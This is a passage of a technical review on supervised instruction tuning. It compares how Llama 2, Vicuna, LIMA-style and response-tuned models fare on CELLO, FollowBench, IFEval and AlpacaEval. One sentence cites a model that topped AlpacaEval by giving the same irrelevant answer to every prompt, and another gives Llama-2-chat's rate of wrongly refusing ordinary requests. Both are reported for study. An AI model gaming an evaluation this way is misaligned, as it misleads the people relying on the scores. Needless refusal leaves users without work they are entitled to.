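CELLO is in Chinese, according to *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group. Touvron and colleagues reported that Llama 2's pretraining data were about 90 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese, and warned that the model might not suit languages other than English. Some developers therefore continued pretraining on Chinese text. Linly and OpenBuddy also added Chinese characters to the vocabulary, the list of tokens a model can read and write. Adding characters gives a model new weights to learn before SFT starts.

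A lack of Chinese pretraining cannot by itself explain Llama-2-chat's low scores. Vicuna had no such extra step and still matched LinkSoul in the 7B size and OpenBuddy in the 13B size. The pattern of Llama-2-chat's scores suggests a more specific problem:

| CELLO result, 13B models | Llama-2-chat | Vicuna v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long text | 0.127 | 0.765 |
| Summaries | 0.108 | 0.723 |
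| Keyword extraction | 0.154 | 0.682 |
| Structured input, such as code or JSON | 0.753 | 0.630 |
| Count limits, across all tasks | 0.674 | 0.640 |

On structured input, Llama-2-chat 13B had the highest score of all 34 models, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.727. It also followed limits on the number of words, sentences or items slightly better than Vicuna. Half of its total deficit comes from three of the eleven tasks: questions, summaries and keyword extraction. The scores for questions and summaries depend entirely on key phrases from the Chinese input.

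An answer in English would contain almost none of those phrases, even if it were correct. Llama-2-chat may often have replied in English. A 2024 study by He and colleagues supports this. They ran the 13B models on IFEval, an English test, and Llama-2-chat met 25.8 percent of the constraints that ask for an answer in a particular language, while Vicuna met 93.6 percent. Replying in English would also explain why size made so little difference on CELLO, where the 70B version of Llama-2-chat scored 0.393, between the 7B and 13B versions. The CELLO scores can't confirm this, because they don't separate wrong answers from correct answers in the wrong language.

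Llama-2-chat also trails on IFEval as a whole, where the prompts are in English. It met every constraint in 29.9 percent of prompts, against 42.3 for Vicuna, 43.1 for WizardLM and 46.0 for OpenChat. The percentages for each type of constraint imply that Vicuna met 94 more of the 834 individual constraints than Llama-2-chat. Constraints on the language of the answer account for only 21 of those 94. Constraints on how an answer must start or end account for another 23, and punctuation constraints for 11. Llama-2-chat met none of the punctuation constraints, and the two models tied on keywords.

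Some of these failures could come from habits of style. Two sample refusals in Touvron and colleagues' paper end by asking whether the model can help with something else. If Llama-2-chat adds such a line to ordinary answers, it will fail any constraint on the final words. Refusals are a less likely cause, since the team found that the model wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests.

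The best evidence for the original inference comes from further training of Llama-2-chat. In the 2024 study, He and colleagues fine-tuned the 13B version on 1,467 English instructions with added constraints, mixed with 10,000 ShareGPT conversations. The model's CELLO score rose from 40.2 to 56.1 out of 100, without extra Chinese pretraining or new vocabulary. This small amount of post-training closed about half of the gap to Vicuna. The result can't show whether the model became better at handling complex instructions or just more likely to answer in Chinese.

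### More constraints reverse the order

FollowBench, the test by Jiang and colleagues that adds constraints one at a time, gives different results for the same models. The table shows the hard satisfaction rate, the percentage of answers that meet every constraint, averaged over six categories of constraint: content, situation, style, format, examples and mixed. The last two columns leave out the examples category.

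| Assistant | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1, without examples | 5, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 58.0 | 51.3 | 47.4 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 69.5 | 42.3 |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 60.8 | 52.0 | 42.2 | 33.3 | 23.9 | 62.5 | 25.7 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 57.0 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 38.1 | 68.4 | 45.7 |
| Vicuna v1.5 13B | 71.2 | 60.2 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 73.9 | 37.3 |
| WizardLM v1.2 13B | 68.8 | 64.1 | 53.1 | 40.8 | 35.8 | 74.6 | 39.9 |

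With one constraint, Vicuna 13B scores 14 points higher than Llama-2-chat 13B, but with five it scores 4 points lower. Among the 7B models, Vicuna goes from 3 points ahead to 11 points behind. WizardLM's score starts near Vicuna's and falls almost as steeply, although its training data were written to be complex. A test with only simple requests would therefore rank these models differently from one with only difficult requests.

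Most of Vicuna's early lead comes from the examples category. Each prompt there shows five solved cases and then a new question to answer in the same format. At level 1 all five cases share one format, and at higher levels the model must pick the right format from several. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat failed all 40 prompts at every level, and the 70B version passed one prompt out of 200. Vicuna 13B passed 57.5 percent at level 1, which accounts for about two thirds of its 14-point lead.

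Those zeros also make Llama-2-chat's decline look smaller, because a score of zero can't fall further. Without the examples category, Llama-2-chat 13B drops by 23 points between one constraint and five, and Vicuna 13B drops by 37. Llama-2-chat still declines more slowly, but the 14-point difference is within a margin of error of about 16 points if one treats all the results as separate samples. Among the 7B models, Llama-2-chat leads at every level without this category, so the ranking doesn't reverse.

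Style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare with a touch of humor, contribute most to Llama-2-chat's advantage on long lists of constraints. Its 13B version met all five style constraints in 86.7 percent of answers, compared with 60 percent for both Vicuna and WizardLM, a difference of 8 prompts out of 30. This difference accounts for more than half of the lead over Vicuna at five constraints when the examples are left out. GPT-4 graded these answers, so part of the advantage could come from a grading bias toward Llama-2-chat's writing style.

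On the Chinese version of FollowBench, Llama-2-chat 13B scored 53.3 with one constraint and Vicuna 13B scored 56.4, so the Chinese prompts did not produce a large gap. With five constraints, Llama-2-chat was ahead, at 29.5 against 22.5. Jiang and colleagues report that these models could understand Chinese and answer in it. GPT-4 graded many of the answers, and it may have accepted some that CELLO's search for key phrases would have rejected. Llama-2-chat's very low CELLO scores therefore probably depend on the combination of Chinese prompts and keyword scoring.

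### What RLHF might have contributed

RLHF could help a model keep track of several constraints, because a person comparing whole answers may reject one that ignores one of them. In SFT, the same omission affects the loss on only a few tokens. Jiang and colleagues mention RLHF and better data as possible reasons why OpenAI's models did better than the open ones.

Touvron and colleagues also describe a case in which RLHF did the opposite. The third RLHF version of Llama-2-chat was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, after the team trained it only on answers from the version just before. They addressed the problem by also training on the best answers from all earlier versions. RLHF can therefore preserve or weaken a model's ability to follow constraints such as rhyme, depending on which answers the developers train it on.

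Ghost Attention, a different part of the training, may explain the advantage on style. The team added this method after the third version to make the model remember an instruction over a long conversation. They wrote synthetic instructions to act as a public figure, speak a certain language or enjoy a certain hobby, and combined them at random. They attached the combined instruction to every user message, had the model answer, and then fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction left only in the first message. This is SFT on data with several constraints, and "act as Napoleon" is close to the style constraints in FollowBench. Given its IFEval result, the 13B model evidently did not learn from this to change languages reliably.

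Llama-2-chat was the only one of these assistants trained with RLHF and the only one from Meta. Any effect of RLHF is therefore mixed with the effects of Meta's annotators, its safety training, Ghost Attention and the answers copied from the 70B model. To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers would need to test Llama-2-chat after SFT and again after RLHF, without Ghost Attention in between. Neither CELLO nor FollowBench includes those checkpoints.

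## How much training data, and of what quality

The makers of the Llama 2 assistants listed between 6,000 and 10 million instruction examples, but the assistants also differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from their scores how much data a model needs. A better test is to train one base model several times with SFT and change only the data. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) did this for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, with more than a thousand trained models, and found no consistent advantage for 20,000 examples over 1,000. However, they didn't test verifiable constraints, and studies that used IFEval suggest that the amount of data matters more for those.

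### One base model, twelve datasets

In the first Tülu study, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's original LLaMA 13B separately on each of 12 public datasets. They tested the models on factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and questions in several languages. For open-ended requests, they used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows eight of the datasets.

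| Dataset | Source of the answers | Examples | Average answer length | Mathematics score | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | various assistants | 168,864 | 358 | 27.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 162 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant 1 | people | 34,795 | 213 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 65 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 210,311 | 53 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
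| Dolly | people | 15,011 | 91 | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| CoT | older datasets, with human-written reasoning | 100,000 | 53 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 | older language datasets | 100,000 | 31 | 20.0 | 3.2 |

No dataset was best at everything. CoT, whose answers spell out their reasoning, gave the best mathematics score and one of the worst win rates. Flan V2 gave the lowest win rate of all 12 but the highest score for factual knowledge. The number of examples explains little, since Baize has six times as many as Open Assistant, yet its win rate is 36 points lower. A mixture of seven datasets had the best average over the six tests, 45.2 against 42.0 for ShareGPT alone, although it came first in only two of them.

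The Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca datasets come closest to a controlled test of answer quality, because they share the same instructions. The win rate rose from 21.9 to 63.1 percent when GPT-4's answers replaced Davinci-003's, but GPT-4's answers were also two and a half times as long. The three datasets with the longest answers produced the three highest win rates, and none of the other nine reached 22 percent. Across the 13B models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. The judge may have rewarded better answers, longer ones or both.

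### Curated, graded and long answers

In 2023 many researchers concluded that a small set of good examples could replace a large one, but they disagreed about what made an example good. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relied on human curation and fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a few examples should be enough for post-training.

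LIMA defined quality as varied requests with answers in a consistent style. The researchers wrote 200 examples and took most of the rest from public websites. They accepted an answer from the question site Stack Exchange only if it had a user score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and didn't use the first person or mention other answers. When people compared assistants on 300 requests, they tended to prefer LIMA to a 65B model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and they rated LIMA's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases.

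Zhou and colleagues also trained 7B models to separate the effects of quality, variety and amount. ChatGPT graded the models' answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data raised the average grade by 0.5 points, and varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions. Training on up to 16 times as much filtered data did not improve the grade.

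AlpaGasus used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade every Alpaca example from 1 to 5 and kept the 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used a much cruder rule and kept the 1,000 examples with the longest answers.

Researchers trained separate copies of Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest grades, and on LIMA's data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest answers beat each of the other three. It won 46.3 percent of comparisons with the model trained on LIMA's data and lost 28.3 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo had given most of the longest examples a grade of 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have excluded them.

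The advantage varied with the test and the base model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent is the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 3.16 percent when trained on the longest answers and 2.74 percent when trained on all of Alpaca. The test has 805 requests, so each figure has a margin of error of a little over one point, and the difference could be chance. With Mistral 7B, the win rates were 7.13 and 3.42 percent, a clear difference. With Llama 2 13B, LIMA's data did slightly better than the longest answers.

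### Whether judges simply like long answers

In one of several tests of this explanation, Zhao and colleagues prevented the model trained on all of Alpaca and the model trained on the best-graded examples from ending an answer before 150 tokens. This made their answers about as long as those of the model trained on long answers, but the judges still preferred the answers of the model trained on long answers. This is weak evidence, because a model that has to continue after its natural stopping point may just add padding. A fairer test used prompts to bring the answers of two Mistral models to similar lengths, 197 tokens for the model trained on all of Alpaca and 184 for the one trained on the longest answers. The judges again preferred the model trained on the longest answers.

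They also collected 425 judgements from people told to ignore length, who chose the model trained on long answers 71 percent of the time. The most convincing result came after the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticize and rewrite the 1,000 longest training answers, improving their structure and level of detail. Training on the rewritten answers raised Llama 2 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 3.16 to 6.00 percent, while the model's own answers became slightly shorter on average. A bias toward longer answers can't explain that gain, though it may well explain part of the others.

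A model used as a judge can still be badly wrong for other reasons. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The model trained on mathematics solved 46.5 percent of the test problems, and the one trained on LIMA solved 14.7 percent. But GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4 percent of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24 percent, evidently because it favored the chatty style despite the mistakes.

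The judges in these studies weren't checking constraints either. Discouragingly, a model they preferred to its rivals apparently couldn't follow a simple request about length. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, the researchers tried to equalize length by prompting for a certain number of paragraphs or as few words as possible, but none of their prompts worked with the Llama 2 7B models, so they used Mistral for that test.

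The selection rules may contribute to this, because a rule that keeps the longest answers discards most cases in which a user asked for a short answer and got one. LIMA required its 400 Stack Exchange answers to be at least 1,200 characters long, or roughly 200 words, so none of them is an example of a summary under 100 words.

### Twelve base models under one protocol

By 2024, researchers had several recipes for good data, each tested on one to three base models with different training settings. Harada and colleagues put 12 base models and many datasets through the same procedure. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and no post-training. Some came from the same family, such as the original Llama 3 8B and two versions that other groups had trained further on Chinese or Japanese text.

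The ten datasets were all in English:

- **General requests:** Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat, a large set of conversations written by ChatGPT
- **Programming:** CodeAlpaca and Magicoder
- **Mathematics:** OpenMathInstruct and MathInstruct
- **Older language tasks:** three parts of FLAN, covering knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension

The main experiment used 1,000 examples from each dataset, so it compared LIMA with a random sample of Alpaca of the same size. The researchers trained every model with the same prompt template and for ten passes over its data. They trained each combination in two ways, by updating all the weights and by LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. They then measured how much each score had changed from the base model's score before this training. Technical problems ruled out two of the base models, leaving ten for most of the analysis.

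Only two of the 12 benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, measure instruction following. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations with two requests each. A version of GPT-4o judged the answers on both benchmarks. Of the other ten, two cover mathematics, two cover programming, three cover factual questions, and three are versions of the same kind of multiple-choice exam in English, Chinese and Japanese. These ten require a little instruction following, because the model has to answer in the expected form, but their scores mostly reflect knowledge and reasoning. The study's conclusions about average performance are therefore mainly about those two abilities.

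Alpaca and UltraChat improved results on most benchmarks, and FLAN made most of them worse. The mathematics datasets helped mainly with mathematics, while Magicoder helped with programming and several other tasks. LIMA brought no large gains over Alpaca and UltraChat. This is evidence against the idea that LIMA's curation makes each example unusually valuable, at least for models of this size and on this mix of tests. The LIMA paper's results came from a 65B model and human judgments of its answers.

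The researchers trained three of the base models, OLMo, Qwen2.5 and the Japanese LLM-jp-3, separately on 1,000 and 20,000 examples. The models trained on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate. But with the same number of passes over the data, 20,000 examples also mean 20 times as many weight updates. Some models may have gained from the variety and lost from the longer training, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

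The best predictor of a dataset's effect was its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the base model finds the text before any fine-tuning. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10. For many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains. Average text length was only modestly related to the results. Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark was almost unrelated to them, with a correlation of 0.11 that could be due to chance.

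Harada and colleagues infer that a model learns best from text close to what it already knows. With only ten datasets, the result could also reflect differences in style or subject between the low-perplexity datasets and the rest. Selecting data for low perplexity could also be a mistake when the goal is to teach a model to follow constraints. A base model assigns very low probability to an answer in which every third word is French, so this selection would tend to remove it, even though the model could learn something from it that ordinary answers don't teach.

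The best dataset depended partly on the base model. Datasets had broadly similar effects across base models, and models from the same family responded most alike, even if one of them had received extra pretraining in another language. But some base models gained from almost every dataset, while others barely changed. Two datasets could also have similar effects on one base model and conflicting effects on another. The relationships between benchmarks were much more stable, so a model that improved on one mathematics test usually improved on the other, whatever its base.

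The base also shaped the fine-tuned models more than the training data did. The researchers recorded the probabilities that 757 of these models gave to text from the tests, then drew a map that placed similar models close together. The models clustered almost perfectly by base and only weakly by training data. Models with the same base can still behave differently. Two models can assign similar probabilities to most text but differ in whether they stop at 100 words.

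### Whether a thousand examples are enough for constraints

Some abilities need more training data than others. In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built a Chinese dataset covering ten abilities, and human reviewers checked every example. They trained Chinese-LLaMA models on a mix of all ten, using between 1 and 1,000 examples per ability, and measured each ability separately. Code generation, biology and history kept improving as the data grew. Creative writing improved early and then leveled off. Ethics and role-play hardly changed.

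Following constraints was not among the ten abilities. Creative writing is probably the closest to general chat, and its plateau fits LIMA's result. However, the creative writing test was unusual in that a model passed an item if it gave a higher probability to a correct answer than to altered versions, some of which ignored the instruction. A model can recognize that a 150-word text breaks a 100-word limit and still exceed that limit in its own writing.

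The same study shows that how training data is divided among abilities can matter as much as how much data there is. Song and colleagues cut ethics and role-play to 64 examples each and added examples of other abilities to keep the total at 10,000. On one Chinese exam benchmark, scores rose from 42.2 to 45.1 for the base model Baichuan2 and from 69.1 to 69.6 for Qwen1.5. If the ability to follow constraints keeps improving with more data, a developer who adds more general conversation may gain little.

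Raghavendra and colleagues measured constraints directly. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and tested them on IFEval. One dataset was Dolly, which has general requests, and the other was Conifer, whose requests contain many constraints. Scores grew roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant fitted to each model and task. Every doubling of the data then multiplies the score by the same factor. If $b$ were 10, for instance, a doubling would raise a score of 40 to about 43. The gains on IFEval were less regular than those in mathematics or programming, so the formula is a rough guide here, but the scores did not level off after the first thousand examples as LIMA's had.

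More recent evidence supports this. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared training on a full dataset with training on small, high-quality subsets chosen by several methods. The subsets gave better results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset was consistently better on IFEval. The paper concludes that instruction following depends more on covering enough kinds of request than on the quality of each example.

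Some evidence suggests that models can learn a single format from very few examples. In mathematics experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, models learned a fixed layout of questions, steps and final answer from just 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving with more data. Zhou and colleagues found that as few as six examples could enable a model to write text with a complex structure.

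These results are compatible with the IFEval results because each type of constraint might need only a handful of examples, but users ask for many types, and a small general dataset can't include enough examples of every one. Suppose one request in 500 specifies the response's last sentence. A random set of 1,000 examples would contain two of these requests on average, and about one set in seven would contain none. A set of 50,000 would contain around 100. Developers can also write examples of the rare types, which should reduce the total they need.

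Coverage is a property of a whole dataset, so grading examples one at a time cannot measure it. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth of Instruction Set* (2025) proposes judging datasets by their coverage and information depth, and reports that both have a strong positive correlation with the trained model's performance.

When constraints are verifiable, the quality of training data can also be judged more directly, by whether each answer meets them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) used this standard to build training data from roughly 15,000 prompts with constraints that the Tülu 3 team had published. A version of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote ten answers to each prompt, and a program discarded duplicates and answers that failed the constraints, leaving 37,000 examples. Selecting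 examples by hand, by a model's general grade or by answer length gives weaker assurance that the answers follow their instructions.

Repeating a small dataset doesn't replace a larger one. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on specific tasks and compared one pass through the data with four. IFEval scores fell in ten of twelve comparisons, by an average of 15 points. On a support task, Qwen3-8B scored 78 percent before this training, 73 percent after two passes and 34 percent after eight. The extra passes eroded a skill the model already had, and a raw base model would have less to lose. The result is still a reason for caution about recipes like LIMA's, which made up to 15 passes through its 1,000 examples.

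### The same data on different base models

In the first Tülu study, Wang and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the base model instead, training four models of about 7 billion parameters on their mixture of seven datasets.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 23.5 | 26.2 |
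| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 57.3 | 45.7 |

Average scores differed by 23.5 points between the best and worst base models. When the researchers kept LLaMA 13B as the base and changed the training data, the averages differed by 24.3 points. On AlpacaEval alone, the data made about twice as much difference as the base. These ranges depend on which models and datasets the researchers chose. Several of the datasets had very short answers that suit old language benchmarks better than a chat assistant, and without them the data would appear to matter less.

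Better data doesn't seem to let a weak base model overtake a strong one trained on the same data. In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, the base model that was ahead with few examples stayed ahead as the number of examples grew. Larger models also tended to gain more from additional data than smaller ones in the same family.

The same dataset can even help one base model and harm another. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi 3 Small on each of four datasets for working with tables. All versions of Mistral lost more than 20 points on IFEval, while the versions of Phi improved. One dataset had a particularly uneven effect on a test that asks whether a table supports or refutes a claim. After training on it, Phi scored 69.6 percent and OLMo 40.6 percent, while Mistral fell from 62.3 percent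 to 11.9 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so Mistral had probably stopped answering in the required form rather than lost its ability to read tables.

Deng and colleagues attribute such differences to the innate characteristics of the base models, but developers had already trained all three models to follow instructions. Phi may have kept its skill with constraints because of its pretraining, or because its earlier post-training had taught that skill more thoroughly. Telling these explanations apart would require testing raw base models, like those Harada and colleagues studied, and adding IFEval or a similar test to the benchmarks.

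## Training on answers alone or on a single task

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models either on answers with the instructions removed or on a single narrow task, such as writing poems. Most of these models could then answer general requests, which suggests that base models already link instructions to suitable answers. The evidence that such models can follow constraints is much weaker. In a related study, a model trained without instructions beat Meta's own assistant on a test of general quality but scored only 36 percent on IFEval, against 76 percent for Meta's.

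### Removing the instructions

Hewitt and colleagues used two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining, while Llama 2 comes with no such assurance. The researchers trained one copy of each base normally, on the 1,030 pairs of instructions and answers in LIMA's dataset. They trained another copy on the same answers but replaced every instruction with an empty string, a method they call response tuning. With $k$ answers, the loss is

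$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{empty instruction})$$

In ordinary SFT, the model can learn how an answer depends on its instruction. Response tuning gives the model no information about this relationship. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting the resulting model to produce nonsense.

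They compared each model with its normally tuned copy on AlpacaEval, correcting for answer length, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality. The Llama 2 base model won 2.4 percent of comparisons, and the response-tuned model won 43.3 percent. For OLMo, the figures were 4.7 and 43.7 percent. These are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations all below 2 points. Including instructions in the training data therefore helped, but the models gained most of the improvement without them.

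Hewitt and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. About a tenth of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, which could reveal the missing instruction. After GPT-4 rewrote those answers without the restatement, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3 percent. The chat template might also have helped, because its markers contain the words "user" and "assistant". Response-tuned Llama 2 still won 41.8 percent of the time when the letters A and B replaced those words.

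An, Kim and Kim independently reached a similar conclusion in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), using four base models and three datasets. Their models trained only on answers responded to a wide range of requests much as normally tuned models did, and learned to refuse unsafe ones. However, the normally tuned models more often chose a format that suited the request. This difference matters for following constraints because many of them concern format.

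### How a base model can favor the right answer and not give it

Hewitt and colleagues also looked for the link between instructions and answers in the base models themselves. They took pairs of examples from the Alpaca dataset and checked how often a model gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than the answer to another instruction:

$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{other answer} \mid \text{instruction})$$

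A model that ignored the instruction would pass this test half the time. Llama 2 passed 80.4 percent of the time before any tuning and 77.4 percent after normal tuning on LIMA. OLMo passed 74.5 percent of the time before tuning and 74.3 percent after. By this measure, tuning did not strengthen the link in either model.

A base model can pass this test and still not answer, because it may give even more probability to text that isn't an answer. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news article in at most 100 words. The base model might give 98 percent of its probability to more news text or further writing exercises, 1.8 percent to summaries of this article and 0.2 percent to answers to other requests. If tuning multiplies the weight of every answer by 200, the shares become about 20, 72 and 8 percent. The model now usually summarizes the right article, although right answers are still nine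 times as likely as wrong ones, as they were before tuning. Tuning might mainly work this way, by raising the probability of answering.

### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still trains a model on a wide variety of good answers. To test whether that variety is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues trained the same base models on five narrow tasks, this time with the instructions included. The table gives each model's win rate against the same base model trained on LIMA.

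| Training task | Examples | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes from their titles | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on four of the five tasks produced models that answered general requests, though none did as well as models trained with response tuning. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because chess games begin with so few different moves that the opening is very easy to learn.

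Some habits from training did carry over. The model trained on recipes began its answer about state names with a hyphen, as all its recipes had. The model trained on mathematics answered general questions in a fairly normal style but tended to end with four hash signs and a number, which is how its training solutions marked the result. A judge of overall quality might overlook that ending, but it would break any constraint on an answer's final words.

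### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then left Llama 2's weights unchanged and adjusted its probabilities with a program of about 20 lines. At each step, the program gives every token $w$ a score $r(w, x)$, where $x$ is the text so far, and combines it with the base model's probability:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w, x)}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score of 1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150. There are three rules:

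1. The score of the token that ends the answer rises steadily with length and would reach 15 at 250 tokens.
2. Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. "I", "We", "should" and parts of the template's markers become less likely, and bullets, headings, line breaks and exclamation marks become more likely.
3. Every token already in the answer has a score of −1.5, which cuts its weight to about a fifth.

The first rule addresses base models' tendency to keep writing, and the third addresses their tendency to produce variations of the same sentence. The researchers chose the scores by hand, using a separate set of 56 requests. With all three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4 percent of comparisons with the copy trained on LIMA, about the same as the best model trained on one task. Its win rate fell to 10.4 percent without the first rule, 16.3 percent without the second, and 14.3 percent without the third.

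None of the rules depends on what the user asked for, so the connection between the request and the content of the answer must come from the base model. Hewitt thinks models trained on one task probably don't learn these particular rules. The experiment shows only that a very simple change can be enough to make a base model answer.

It also shows that such a change can do little to help a model meet constraints. All the answers ended before 250 tokens, so this system would fail every request for more than 400 words, a typical IFEval constraint. The third rule would also make it harder to use a keyword three times.

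### Training on continued web text

In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) cut each of 80,000 web texts at a random point in its middle half and had GPT-4 Turbo write a new ending. They then trained base models to produce these endings from the beginnings, so the training data contained neither instructions nor ordinary answers. GPT-4 graded the trained models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations.

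| Base model | Before training | After training on continued text | Developer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.88 | 5.12 | 6.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.73 | 7.29 | 6.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.50 | 7.03 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.71 | 8.18 | 8.63 |

All four models improved, and Mistral 7B overtook its developer's first assistant. Training on the original endings did not help; Llama 2 7B scored 3.82 and Mistral 7B scored 3.57. It evidently mattered that GPT-4 Turbo had written the new endings.

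GPT-4 Turbo was already an assistant, so the endings it wrote may have taught the models an assistant's style even without instructions. Instructions hidden in the training text are a less likely explanation. GPT-4o flagged instructional content in only 0.7 percent of a sample, and in a smaller experiment with Mistral 7B, filtering out instructions and conversations changed the score only from 6.28 to 6.26. The study supports the idea that base models need little help to start answering, but it is a less direct test than response tuning because its training text came from a model that already followed instructions.

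### Scores on constraints

AlpacaEval measures general quality on mostly simple requests, and its judges can make serious mistakes. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) cites a demonstration that a model can reach a top score by giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. Hewitt and colleagues' models did not do this, since their sample answers address the questions. But a win rate of 43 percent does not measure how often a model keeps to a word limit.

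No one appears to have published scores on IFEval, or on any test with several constraints per request, for the response-tuned models, the models trained on one task or the rule-based system, even in 2025 and 2026. The experiment would take little compute, since it only requires running IFEval on two copies of a small base model, one trained with instructions and one without.

Xie and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They trained Llama 3 8B on 300,000 web texts that GPT-4o mini had continued, and compared it with three other models built on the same base. Two of the three were trained on Magpie, a dataset of conversations written by Meta's 70B assistant, and one of them also had preference training. Arena Hard is a set of 500 difficult user questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

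| Training of Llama 3 8B | Arena Hard win rate (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued web text | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| Magpie conversations | 20.6 | 38.6 |
| Magpie, then preference training | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Meta's own post-training | 20.6 | 76.1 |

The model trained on web text scored 13 points higher than Meta's assistant on Arena Hard but 40 points lower on IFEval. The Arena Hard lead may be inflated, because GPT-4 judges can favor models trained on text from GPT-4's own model family. A program scores IFEval, so judge bias can't explain the 40-point gap, which is about ten times the margin of error for a test of this size.

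The missing instructions are probably not the main reason for the gap. The Magpie model was trained on 300,000 conversations that included instructions, and it scored less than 3 points higher on IFEval, a difference that could be chance. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Xie and colleagues used LoRA, while training the Magpie models updated all their weights. Still, Meta's post-training evidently provided something that ordinary conversations lacked.

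Differences in how many training examples contain constraints may be one reason. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted curves for Llama 3 8B that imply an IFEval score of about 46 after training on 5,000 of Dolly's general requests and about 64 after training on 5,000 of Conifer's constraint-heavy ones. So even when the training data included instructions, the model learned much less about constraints from data that rarely mentioned them.

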